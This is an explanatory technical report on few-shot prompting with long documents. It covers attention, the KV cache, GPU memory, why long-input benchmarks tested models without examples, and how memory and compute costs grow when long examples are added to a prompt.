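# Few-shot prompting on long inputs: memory limits, efficient attention and long-context language models

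## What are few-shot prompting, a context window and a KV cache?

In few-shot prompting, the input to a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) contains a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. This requires no training run, and for short tasks such as labelling a sentence it takes very little extra computation. It takes much more when the task involves long documents. An example of how to summarise a meeting contains a whole meeting transcript, so adding five examples makes the input about six times as long as the transcript alone. For years, inputs of that size exceeded both the length models could accept and the memory of the available hardware.

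Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) use a figure of about 1.33 tokens per English word, though the ratio varies with the text and the model. The prompt is everything the user or the software gives the model, including instructions, examples, documents and the question. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can process at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The models that Belcak and colleagues list have windows from 200,000 tokens (Claude Opus 4.5) to 1.05 million (GPT 5.6 Sol). For comparison, *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long.

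### Solved examples in a prompt

Here is a small few-shot prompt for sentiment labelling. It follows a template from *Structured Prompting* (2022), a paper on fitting more examples into a prompt:

```
Decide whether each sentence is Positive or Negative.

Sentence: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: Negative
Sentence: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
Sentence: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:
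```

The model continues the text, probably with "Positive". The two completed lines are the examples, also called demonstrations or shots. Without them, the prompt would be zero-shot, with only an instruction and a question. The full prompt is roughly 50 tokens long.

The names come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which used "few-shot" for as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot now tends to mean a handful of examples, and many-shot means dozens to thousands, though *AdapShot* (2026), a paper on choosing the number of examples, puts many-shot at hundreds to thousands. There is no sharp border, and some of the original few-shot prompts would count as many-shot today.

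Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. (Fine-tuning does, and usually takes thousands of examples or more.) The examples show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are allowed and what form the answer should take. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much more the examples contribute by replacing their correct labels with random ones. Across 12 models, scores mostly fell by no more than 5 points. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text often lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in the affected setups. These tests covered classification and multiple-choice questions on models no larger than GPT-3. They provide little evidence of how well examples work for meeting summaries, which have no fixed set of labels and where examples have to convey other things, such as length and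 level of detail.

### One attention step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. So the word "Negative" in the second line of the sentiment prompt can affect the answer in the last line only through attention.

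Attention starts by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value is the content that gets passed on if the match is good. For the last token of the sentiment prompt, the colon where the answer must follow, the computation runs like this:

1. Take the dot product of the colon's query with the key of every token up to and including the colon itself. A large product means a close match.
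2. Divide each product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
3. Apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply every token's value by its weight and add them up. The sum is the colon's output.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the four steps become one formula:

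$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For example, suppose $d$ is 64 and there are only three tokens to match, with dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first token would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the scaling because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into a range where training makes almost no progress.

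Attention compares each token with all earlier ones because the relevant ones aren't known in advance. The sentence that settles a question about a contract may be ten tokens back or ten thousand, and the comparison produces the weights that single it out. Older recurrent networks passed information along one token at a time, so information from distant words had to go through many steps, while attention links any two positions in a single step. The model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

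The model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which makes $N(N+1)/2$ comparisons for a prompt of $N$ tokens. That is 1,275 comparisons for 50 tokens and 5,050 for 100, so doubling the length takes about four times the work. Many of these comparisons yield weights close to zero. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse*, note that in practice a token draws heavily on only a small subset of the earlier ones. Sparse attention methods try to skip the rest, but it is difficult to guess which tokens will matter before doing the full comparison.

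A single set of weights can express only one pattern of relevance at a time, so each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. Each head has its own matrices for queries, keys and values, though some newer designs share keys and values between heads. The 2017 transformer had 8 heads per attention layer. Meta's Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with 64 query heads each, so it makes the 1,275 comparisons for a 50-token prompt 5,120 times.

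### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model generates an answer in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring another pass through all the layers. Prefill accounts for most of the wait before an answer begins, and decode determines how fast the rest appears.

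During decode only the newest token needs a fresh query. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, writes the attention step for that token as

$$o_t=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $q_t$ is one vector, while $K$ and $V$ still hold the keys and values of every token so far. Computing those again at each step would mean repeating the prefill for every token of the answer. Fortunately there is no need. Because of the mask, nothing that comes later can alter an earlier token's vectors, so its keys and values stay the same however the text goes on. The software therefore keeps them, and this store is the KV cache. Each decode step reads the whole cache and appends one token's keys and values to it. Old queries can go, since no later step uses them.

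Every layer computes its own keys and values, so the cache holds a set for each layer. Each token adds a fixed amount to the cache, about a third of a megabyte in Llama-3-70B.

Because of the mask, if two prompts begin with exactly the same tokens, the keys and values for that beginning are also the same, and a second request can reuse them. This is called prefix caching, and Jin and colleagues name few-shot examples as a typical use. If the examples come first and the test input last, the model has to process the examples only once. The reuse works only within the same model, and changing a word in the first example makes the cache unusable for everything after it.

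Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens at once. In decode, the processor has to fetch all the weights and the whole cache for each token, so the limit is how fast it can read memory. Singh calculates that, for a single request with 16-bit weights, decode performs about one arithmetic operation per byte fetched. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre processor, could perform about 295 in the same time, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

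### GPU memory and on-chip memory

The word "memory" can mean two things here, and it is easy to mix them up. GPU memory is the large store attached to a graphics processor (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, on data-centre cards). It must hold the model's weights and the KV cache. On-chip memory, or SRAM, sits inside the processor next to the arithmetic units and holds only the small blocks of data they are working on. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, give figures for Nvidia's A100:

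| | GPU memory (HBM) | On-chip memory (SRAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40–80 GB | 192 KB in each of 108 units, about 20 MB in all |
| Speed | 1.5–2.0 TB per second | about 19 TB per second |
| Holds | weights, KV cache | the blocks in use at the moment |

On-chip memory is thus about ten times as fast as off-chip memory and a few thousand times smaller. A long attention computation has to move its data between the two in pieces, and these transfers can take up much of its running time.

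When a program stops with an "out of memory" error, the GPU has normally run out of memory. *AdapShot* reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered science questions with 512 examples in the prompt but crashed for lack of memory with 1,024. This limit depends on the machine and is separate from the context window, which depends on the model and how an operator has configured it. A prompt has to fit within both.

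### Many short examples, or a few long ones

A few-shot prompt can be long because it contains many examples or because each example is long. The term "long-context in-context learning" often refers to prompts with many examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put up to 3,000 examples into a prompt, but the examples in their classification tasks averaged only 21 to 27 tokens. Even in their one summarisation task, which used short chat conversations, examples averaged 168 tokens.

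In long-input tasks, the task's own input, such as a contract, a transcript or a book, runs to thousands of tokens or more before anyone adds an example. What counts as long keeps changing. In *Can Few-shot Work in Long-Context?*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) applied the word to inputs of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, while Belcak and colleagues reserve it for about 256,000 and up. If a prompt contains five solved examples and a test input, all of them meeting transcripts, and a transcript with its summary takes about 14,400 tokens, the total is about 86,500. With books of about 65,700 tokens each, close to the length of *The Great Gatsby*, the total is about 394,000.

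| Prompt | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens | Length without the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question labelling, Bertsch and colleagues | 2,000 | 23 | about 45,000 | about 20 |
| Chat summaries, Bertsch and colleagues | 250 | 168 | about 42,000 | under 170 |
| Meeting transcripts | 5 | 14,400 | about 86,500 | about 14,400 |
| Books | 5 | 65,700 | about 394,000 | about 65,700 |

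The cases differ in the last column. When examples are short, the prompt's writer can choose its length. In the question-labelling case, dropping half of the 2,000 examples halves the prompt and still leaves 1,000. A prompt about books is harder to shorten because the zero-shot prompt is already long and every example adds about as much again, so a prompt with $k$ examples is roughly $k+1$ times as long as the zero-shot prompt. Five examples mean about six times the tokens and, since the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the length, about 36 times the comparisons.

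Results from many-shot prompting therefore don't carry over directly to a prompt with five example books. A model given 2,000 labelled questions can learn dozens of category names from them, and a test question may closely resemble one of the 2,000. Five books cover far fewer cases. The model must also locate information within each book and avoid confusing the test book with the other five.

The rest of this report mainly covers prompts with a few long examples, which researchers have studied much less. In 2024, Cattan and colleagues called few-shot methods "under-explored" for long contexts because models already struggled with one long input, and examples of similar length would probably make this worse. Their method avoids long examples by generating short questions and answers about the test document. Shortening the examples is still common. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context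 Ensembles* (2026) uses a dataset whose documents average 461 sentences. It cuts each example down to the sentences that belong to the answer, a few of their neighbours and a random sample of the rest, and includes only the test document in full.

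## Why have long-input benchmarks tested models without examples?

If each input has $n$ tokens, a prompt with $k$ examples and the test input needs about $(k+1)n$ tokens, ignoring the instructions and answers. A context window of $W$ tokens therefore fits at most $W/n-1$ examples, rounded down. If this number is negative, the window is too small even for the test input.

The meeting transcripts and books in the previous section come from *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models, with ten tasks on long texts. One of them, QMSum, has queries about meeting transcripts, which average 10,839 words. Another, NarrativeQA, has questions about books and film scripts averaging 49,384 words. At 1.33 tokens per word, these averages give the figures used earlier, about 14,400 and 65,700 tokens. The conversion is rough, but a later benchmark,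 *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gives a median for NarrativeQA in the same range, 73,000 tokens.

Here is how many examples of average length would fit, for five of the ten tasks and three window sizes:

| Task | Average input in tokens | Window of 8,192 | Window of 128,000 | Window of 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions on Wikipedia paragraphs) | 2,300 | 2 | about 55 | about 110 |
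| Qasper (questions on scientific papers) | 4,700 | 0 | 26 | 53 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 9,700 | input too long | 12 | 25 |
| QMSum (queries on meetings) | 14,400 | input too long | 7 | 16 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on books and scripts) | 65,700 | input too long | 0 | 2 |

The largest window of any general-purpose model that Shaham and colleagues tested in 2023 was 8,192 tokens. Windows of 128,000 were common by late 2024, and Belcak and colleagues report about 256,000 or more for many of today's frontier models. The average input in each of the ten tasks would have exceeded GPT-3's 2,048-token window. At average lengths, only MuSiQue left room for even one example in a window of 8,192. An evaluator could pick shorter documents as examples, but an example much shorter than the test input is a poorer guide to it.

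### When one input was already too long

The seven general-purpose models in ZeroSCROLLS had windows of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and for the commercial ones that had to cover the output as well. When a text was too long, Shaham and colleagues cut it off and added a line telling the model that the rest was missing. OpenAI's GPT-4 could therefore read a little over half of an average meeting transcript and about an eighth of an average book. In a sample of 200 NarrativeQA questions, it replied 30 times that it couldn't answer because the trimmed text did not contain the answer. (Anthropic's Claude, with a window of about the same size, did so only 5 times.)

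An example in the prompt would have left even less room for the test document, and there is some evidence that this would have lowered scores. Claude averaged 36.3 points across the ten tasks with 4,096 tokens of input and 39.1 with 8,000, so an example that filled half the window would have had to add almost 3 points to make up for the lost text. Input length mattered more for Flan-T5, an open model from Google, which rose from 20.8 points at 1,024 tokens to 29.9 at 8,192.

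Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, tested eight models on 27 text-generation tasks in 14 languages, many of them news summarization. For the few-shot runs, they gave one example, picked at random from the training data, and cut inputs to 2,048 tokens. They explained that inputs or outputs were often very long. The long inputs included news articles, which ran to about 4,150 tokens in one German and Spanish dataset, so the cut removed roughly half of a typical article. The missing text mattered for some tasks. Among the models they fine-tuned, a 3-billion-weight model designed for long inputs benefited from the extra text on this dataset and on a set of how-to guides, even compared with a related model almost four times its size.

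### The reasons evaluators gave

Shaham and colleagues designed ZeroSCROLLS to test models without examples. An earlier benchmark, SCROLLS, came with training data, and the leading methods fine-tuned a separate model for each of its tasks. By 2023, general-purpose models could attempt a task from an instruction alone, and ZeroSCROLLS was meant to measure this ability. It has an instruction for each task and includes test sets and small validation sets, but no training data. Examples mostly didn't fit in the input either, but Shaham and colleagues don't give this as their reason for leaving them out.

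Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) give a different reason in *LongBench v2*, a benchmark of 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000 words (about 72,000 tokens). They ran the models without examples, once answering directly and once writing out a chain of reasoning first, and they justify this setup by the complex reasoning that the questions require. That explains the chain of reasoning better than it explains the lack of examples. Most examples would not have fit anyway, because two texts of median length exceed the 128,000-token window of all ten open models in the comparison.

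"Zero-shot" here means only that the prompt contains no solved LongBench question. In 21 of the 503 questions, the long text is itself a collection of labelled examples, and the task is to label a new case.

A third kind of reason is unrelated to input length. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, uses zero-shot prompts for its main results. It describes these prompts as closest to how people query models in practice, and it also avoids examples because their choice and order can affect scores.

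Yen and colleagues came closest to citing length as a reason to leave out examples. They put two examples in the prompt for nearly every task in HELMET, but for questions and summaries on long documents, they replaced the document in each example with a placeholder phrase, which they said was to save tokens. The model saw a sample question and its answer, but not the text that connects them.

Hardly any paper, even from 2025 or 2026, gives GPU memory or the context window as its reason for leaving out examples. Prompt length alone was clearly enough to rule them out in 2023, even if evaluators rarely said so. It explains later practice less well, because zero-shot testing remained the norm even though by late 2024 a 128,000-token window could hold seven example transcripts plus the test transcript. Such a prompt could still exceed the GPU memory of a given machine. Cost probably also played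 a part. Shaham and colleagues capped each task at 500 test cases to keep the benchmark affordable. Running the 281 QMSum cases once takes about 4 million input tokens, and adding five examples to each prompt would raise that to 24 million.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

The ZeroSCROLLS instruction for NarrativeQA was to answer as concisely as possible, using a single phrase if possible, but GPT-4 tended to write full sentences. Shaham and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4's answers and found that only 71 had the requested format, compared with 191 of Claude's.

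This hurt GPT-4's score because the metric, F1, counts shared words. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "in the lighthouse", removing common words such as "in" and "the" leaves only "lighthouse". A model that answers "the lighthouse" gets an F1 of 1. If it answers "The captain hides the letters in the lighthouse", four words remain and only one matches. Precision is then 1/4 and recall is 1, so F1 drops to 0.4, even though the answer is just as correct.

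GPT-4 scored 27.6 on NarrativeQA and Claude scored 32.6, but when Shaham and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand, ignoring format, GPT-4 was correct more often. Ignoring format also put GPT-4 ahead of the open model Flan-UL2 on Qasper, where Flan-UL2 had the higher F1, and narrowed Flan-UL2's lead on MuSiQue. However, GPT-4 and Claude received slightly different prompts. Following Anthropic's documentation, the evaluators asked Claude to put its final answer between tags, which may have helped it keep to a short phrase.

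Examples would probably have prevented many of these errors. Yen and colleagues describe the same problem in later benchmarks, where models wrote long answers when short ones were required. They report that two examples improved results significantly, both for models trained to follow instructions and for base models, which have no such training. The examples for long-document tasks had a placeholder instead of the document's text, so the gain on those tasks can't have come from seeing how an answer relates to a long text. A question and short answer are enough to show the format, and they take only a few dozen tokens.

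It is much less clear what else evaluators lose by leaving out full examples. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on sparse attention, describes the examples in most of its long-context tests as only "formatting guides". The exceptions are classification tasks with numbers as labels, where only the examples show which number stands for which category. Meeting summaries probably fall between the two. A sample summary without its transcript shows length and style but not what the writer chose to leave out, and that may be the main thing an example can teach.

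Clearer instructions are an alternative, but instructions can conflict. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity*, one instruction required models to show their calculation steps and another prohibited any preamble. The paper identifies this conflict as one source of the gap it measures between correct content and correct format.

### Comparisons with fine-tuned models

The format problem also distorts comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has seen many reference answers for the task and has learned how long they are and how they are worded. A zero-shot model has to guess this from a sentence or two of instructions. Shaham and colleagues compared GPT-4 with CoLT5, a model that its developers had fine-tuned separately for each task:

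| Task | Metric | GPT-4, zero-shot | CoLT5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | word overlap | 26.3 | 41.0 |
| SummScreenFD (TV episode summaries) | word overlap | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| QMSum | word overlap | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| Qasper | word overlap | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| NarrativeQA | word overlap | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| QuALITY (multiple choice) | correct letter | 89.2 | 47.0 |

CoLT5 leads on all five tasks where the metric counts overlapping words or phrases. GPT-4 scores nearly twice as high as CoLT5 on QuALITY, where the wording of the answer doesn't affect the score. These results don't clearly show that CoLT5 understands long documents better.

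The largest gap, on GovReport, has at least two causes besides any difference in ability. The instruction asked for a one-page summary, and every zero-shot model that Shaham and colleagues examined wrote summaries shorter than the references, which lowered their scores. CoLT5 could also read 16,384 tokens, enough for an average report, while GPT-4's window was too short to fit all of it. The published scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

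Giving the model one example does not make the comparison with fine-tuning fair either. The largest model that Maynez and colleagues tested, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, scored 22.7 with one example on the English part of the news dataset XL-Sum and 44.3 after fine-tuning. On another news dataset, XSum, its score rose from 28.6 to 36.5. Some of these gains surely reflect real improvement, but the researchers warn that overlap metrics are "not calibrated for few-shot learning" and consider human judges vital for any comparison of few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. Five or ten examples might narrow the gap further, but Maynez and colleagues used one example and shortened inputs, so their results can't show whether more examples would do so.

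### Truncation with larger windows

Evaluators still cut inputs, partly because some models have small windows. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) used Llama 3, which has a window of 8,192 tokens. Reserving 1,024 tokens for the summary left 7,168 for the instruction and the document, and the evaluators trimmed any document that did not fit. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) had a limit of 4,096 tokens and used only the abstracts of papers, since full papers would not have fitted. Neither study had room for an example containing a full-length document.

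Truncation can lower the quality of the output. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a study of summaries of long documents with images, a model with a 32,000-token window got notably low scores for completeness on documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens because it never received the end of the text. Some inputs exceed even the larger windows of 2026. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on a set of LongBench v2 questions about computer code whose inputs average 1.65 million tokens. With plain truncation, these models could read at most about 15% of an average input.

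Models that reason at length before answering have less room for input, because the reasoning counts towards the window's limit. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) trained two small models on long texts that the models had written themselves, then tested them on LongBench v2 with its official zero-shot script. Qwen3-8B, one of the two, had a window of 131,072 tokens in these tests. Wan and Chen allowed it up to 51,200 tokens of output, which left about 79,000 for the input, and they cut the middle out of anything longer. The median LongBench v2 text, at about 72,000 tokens, just fits. The five-example transcript prompt, at 86,500 tokens, is too long, though a four-example version would fit.

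Some inputs were cut shorter than the window required. The other model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, had a window of 262,144 tokens. With the same 51,200 tokens reserved for output, it could have taken inputs of more than 200,000, but Wan and Chen cut them to 120,000. Evaluators sometimes shorten texts by design too. Yen and colleagues, for example, trim documents to fixed lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens to measure how scores change with length.

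Keeping the full input can be worse than cutting it if too little space remains for the answer. On another benchmark, with document sets of 72,000 to 115,000 tokens, Wan and Chen gave Qwen3-8B the full input and let it respond in whatever remained of the context window. After they trained the model, 120 of its 200 responses contained no answer, and they report that it often ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

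## How much memory and computing does a long prompt need?

A longer prompt increases four demands on the machine. They grow at different rates and use up different parts of the machine, so which one causes trouble depends on the prompt, the software and the number of requests running at once. In this table, $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and the last column shows the effect of adding five examples, which makes the prompt six times as long.

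| Cost | What it uses up | Growth | Effect of five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of attention scores, if the software stores it | GPU memory | $n^2$ | 36 times |
| KV cache | GPU memory | $n$ | 6 times |
| Prefill computation | arithmetic speed | $n$ for the weights, $n^2$ for attention | between 6 and 36 times |
| Memory reads for each generated token | memory bandwidth | fixed for the weights, $n$ for the cache | between 1 and 6 times |

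The score table and the KV cache determine whether a prompt fits in GPU memory. If the software stores the score table, the table exceeds the available memory first. Current software avoids storing it, so the limit is normally the memory left for the cache after loading the weights. Once a prompt fits, the prefill computation determines how long the first token takes, and memory reads determine how fast the rest of the answer appears.

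The calculations below use Llama-3-70B with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. As mentioned earlier, the model has 80 layers and 64 query heads per layer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also lists 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of 8,192 numbers, which makes 128 per query head. The original Llama 3 couldn't accept even one average transcript, so the figures show how much memory and computing a model of this shape would need, regardless of the context window a particular release supports.

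### The table of attention scores

The attention formula starts with $QK^{\top}$, a table with one row and one column per token. For the meeting prompt, with its five example transcripts and the test transcript, the table has 86,500 × 86,500 entries, or about 7.5 billion. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 15 GB for one head in one layer. The mask makes nearly half of the entries useless, but standard software stored the full table.

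As Dao and colleagues describe, the software writes the scores to GPU memory and reads them back to apply softmax. It then writes the resulting weights as a second table of the same size and reads that table to combine the values. The two tables together take 30 GB per head. If the software computes all 64 heads of a layer at once, the scores alone take about 960 GB. It can reuse the space for the next layer, so the total doesn't grow with the number of layers.

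At GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, the same table of attention scores takes about 8 MB per head, which is manageable. But with 64 heads at once, the tables fill an H100's 80 GB of memory at 25,000 tokens, which is less than two average transcripts. The book prompt would need 310 GB per head.

A layer needs the table of scores only until it has computed its output. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks in on-chip memory and never stores it whole. Storing the table is a problem only during prefill. Decode handles one new query at a time, so the table is a single row, about 173 KB per head for the meeting prompt.

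### The KV cache

Unlike the scores, the keys and values have to stay in memory until the answer is complete. For every token, each layer stores one key and one value for each key-value head, so the size of the cache is

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times h_{kv}\times d\times b\times n$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads per layer, $d$ the length of each key or value, $b$ the bytes per number and $n$ the number of tokens. The 2 at the front counts the key and the value. Singh uses this formula, as do Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MCF*, a paper on spreading long prompts over several machines. For Llama-3-70B it gives

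$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2=327{,}680\ \text{bytes per token}$$

The weights take another 140 GB, since there are about 70 billion of them at 2 bytes each.

| Input | Tokens | KV cache | Cache and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript, no examples | 14,400 | 4.7 GB | 145 GB |
| Meeting prompt, five examples | 86,500 | 28 GB | 168 GB |
| One book, no examples | 65,700 | 21.5 GB | 162 GB |
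| Book prompt, five examples | 394,000 | 129 GB | 269 GB |

The weights alone are too large for one H100. Singh calculates that Nvidia's B200, a newer data-centre processor with 192 GB of memory, can hold the weights and about 159,000 tokens of cache. The meeting prompt fits, but the book prompt fits only without its five examples, so including them requires a second processor.

Smaller models need less memory. Llama-3-8B stores 131,072 bytes per token, which comes to 11 GB for the meeting prompt and 52 GB for the book prompt, and its weights take another 16 GB. By the formula, either prompt fits on one H100 along with the weights.

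The cache's memory use depends as much on the model's design as on the model's size. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate a cache of 618 GB for GPT-3 at 128K tokens. (This is Rohit Singh; Tejinder Singh wrote the KV-cache paper.) At that rate, the cache for the meeting prompt would take about 408 GB, more than GPT-3's 350 GB of weights. GPT-3 stores separate keys and values for every head, while in Llama-3-70B eight query heads share each set of keys and values. Without this sharing, Llama-3-70B's cache for the meeting prompt would take 227 GB instead of 28 GB.

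Memory use is higher than the weights plus the cache because prefill also creates temporary data. Du, Wang and colleagues (*PrefillOnly*, 2025) recorded memory use while Llama-3.1-8B read a 32,768-token prompt and found regular spikes. The spikes came from the feed-forward network, which briefly holds 28,672 numbers per token, 14 times as many as one layer's part of the cache. For the meeting prompt, this temporary data would add about 5 GB to the 11 GB cache.

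The extra memory can considerably reduce the maximum prompt length. On an Nvidia L4, a 24 GB card, the weights of Llama-3.1-8B leave about 8 GB, which is enough to cache 60,000 tokens according to the formula. Du and colleagues could process only 24,000 tokens with an ordinary setup. When the software processed the prompt in chunks, which keeps the temporary data small, the limit rose to 46,000. It is therefore safer to treat the cache formula as a minimum than as an estimate of total memory.

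### The prefill computation

Prefill has two parts. In the first, every token passes through all the weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. With $P$ weights and $n$ tokens, that makes $2Pn$ operations. The second part is attention. The token at position $t$ compares its query with $t$ keys and then combines $t$ values, which takes $4Lh_qdt$ operations over all layers and query heads ($h_q$ is the number of query heads per layer). Adding this up over all positions gives Singh's formula for the whole prefill:

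$$2Pn+2Lh_qd\,n(n+1)$$

For the running examples, in units of $10^{15}$ operations, this comes to:

| Input | Weights | Attention | Attention's share | Time at B200 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 2.0 | 0.3 | 12% | 1.5 s |
| Meeting prompt | 12.1 | 9.8 | 45% | 14 s |
| One book | 9.2 | 5.7 | 38% | 9 s |
| Book prompt | 55.2 | 203.5 | 79% | 164 s |

The times are based on Singh's assumption that a B200 reaches 70% of its peak speed. Two processors could at best halve the 164 seconds for the book prompt.

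Adding five examples increases the computation for attention 36-fold but the computation with the weights only sixfold. The total therefore rises by a factor of about 10 for meetings and 17 for books. The factor is larger for books because attention already makes up more of the computation when the model reads a single book.

The factor of 36 also applies only if the model processes the whole prompt. With prefix caching, it processes only the test transcript, but the transcript's tokens must still attend to the examples, so attention takes 11 times as much computation as it would for the transcript alone.

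The two parts of the formula, computation for attention and for the weights, are equal at about 107,000 tokens in Llama-3-70B and about 61,000 in Llama-3-8B. *Fast Forward* (2026), a paper on speeding up prefill, gives a typical figure of 28,000, but it compares attention only with the feed-forward layers and leaves out the other weights. The quadratic growth of attention therefore hardly matters for an average transcript without examples, but it accounts for most of the wait when the prompt contains several books.

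Measurements support this, though they don't all follow the formula closely. In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) timed a model with 4 billion weights on Nvidia H20 processors. At 256,000 tokens, attention took 58 seconds, or 89.5% of the time to the first token. At a million tokens, it took more than an hour, or 98.6%. A prompt four times as long needs 16 times the attention work, which should take about 15 minutes, so something other than the extra arithmetic must have slowed the longer run. Chen points out that FlashAttention reduces memory traffic but not the number of operations.

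Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicKV*, a paper on compressing the KV cache, report prefill times for Llama-3.1-8B on an H800, a close relative of the H100:

| Prompt length | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill time | 13.7 s | 57.3 s | 242 s | 1,002 s | 4,094 s |

Each time the prompt doubles in length, processing it takes slightly more than four times as long. For the longest contexts, Qiang and colleagues timed some of the attention layers and extrapolated from those. Singh's formula gives only about 9 seconds for 128K tokens on this kind of processor. The prototype may have been processing four prompts at once, as it did in the decoding speed tests, which would explain much of the difference. Even so, the times in the table for Llama-3-70B are probably too short.

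### Memory reads for each generated token

Decode needs far less arithmetic than prefill. To generate one token, the processor performs about two operations per weight and computes attention for a single query over the cache. Reading the weights and the cache from GPU memory takes most of the time.

Engineers describe this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads. Every processor has a break-even value, called the ridge point, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. For the H100, this gives the 295 operations per byte mentioned earlier:

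$$\frac{989.5\times 10^{12}\ \text{operations per second}}{3.35\times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}}\approx 295\ \text{operations per byte}$$

Faster arithmetic helps a program only if it is above the ridge point, because a program below that point spends most of its time waiting for data.

Decode is far below the ridge point. For a single request, each 2-byte weight is used in two operations, so the weights have an intensity of 1 operation per byte. For each cached token, a query head performs about $4d$ operations, half to match the key and half to add in the value, and reads $2d$ numbers, or $4d$ bytes, so the cache's intensity is also about 1. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share the same keys and values, which raises the cache's intensity to 8, still about 37 times below the ridge point.

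Qiang and colleagues measured the imbalance while Llama-3.1-8B was generating text from a 256K-token prompt on an Nvidia A800. The memory connection was 90.5% busy, while the processor's general-purpose arithmetic units (CUDA cores) were about 10% busy. The attention software was already highly optimised, so poor programming doesn't explain the idle units.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than processor speed, which is a problem for long prompts. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing.

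Dividing the bytes read per token by the memory bandwidth gives a lower bound on the time per token. A B200 reads 8 TB per second. For one transcript without examples, Llama-3-70B has to read about 145 GB per token, which takes at least 18 milliseconds. With five examples, it reads 168 GB, which takes at least 21 milliseconds. The examples slow down generation by only about 16% because the weights account for most of the data read in both cases. This holds only while the processor serves one request at a time.

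### Batching and the cache

Commercial servers usually generate the next token for many requests together, in a batch, because the processor can then fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. A batch of eight raises the intensity of the weights from 1 to 8, and a batch of about 295 would raise it to the H100's ridge point.

Batching doesn't raise the intensity of attention over the cache, because each request has its own keys and values. Eight requests need eight times the attention arithmetic and eight times the cache reads. According to Singh, decoding with Llama-3-70B at a context of 128,000 tokens has an overall intensity of 2.6 for one request, and no batch size can raise it above 11.3.

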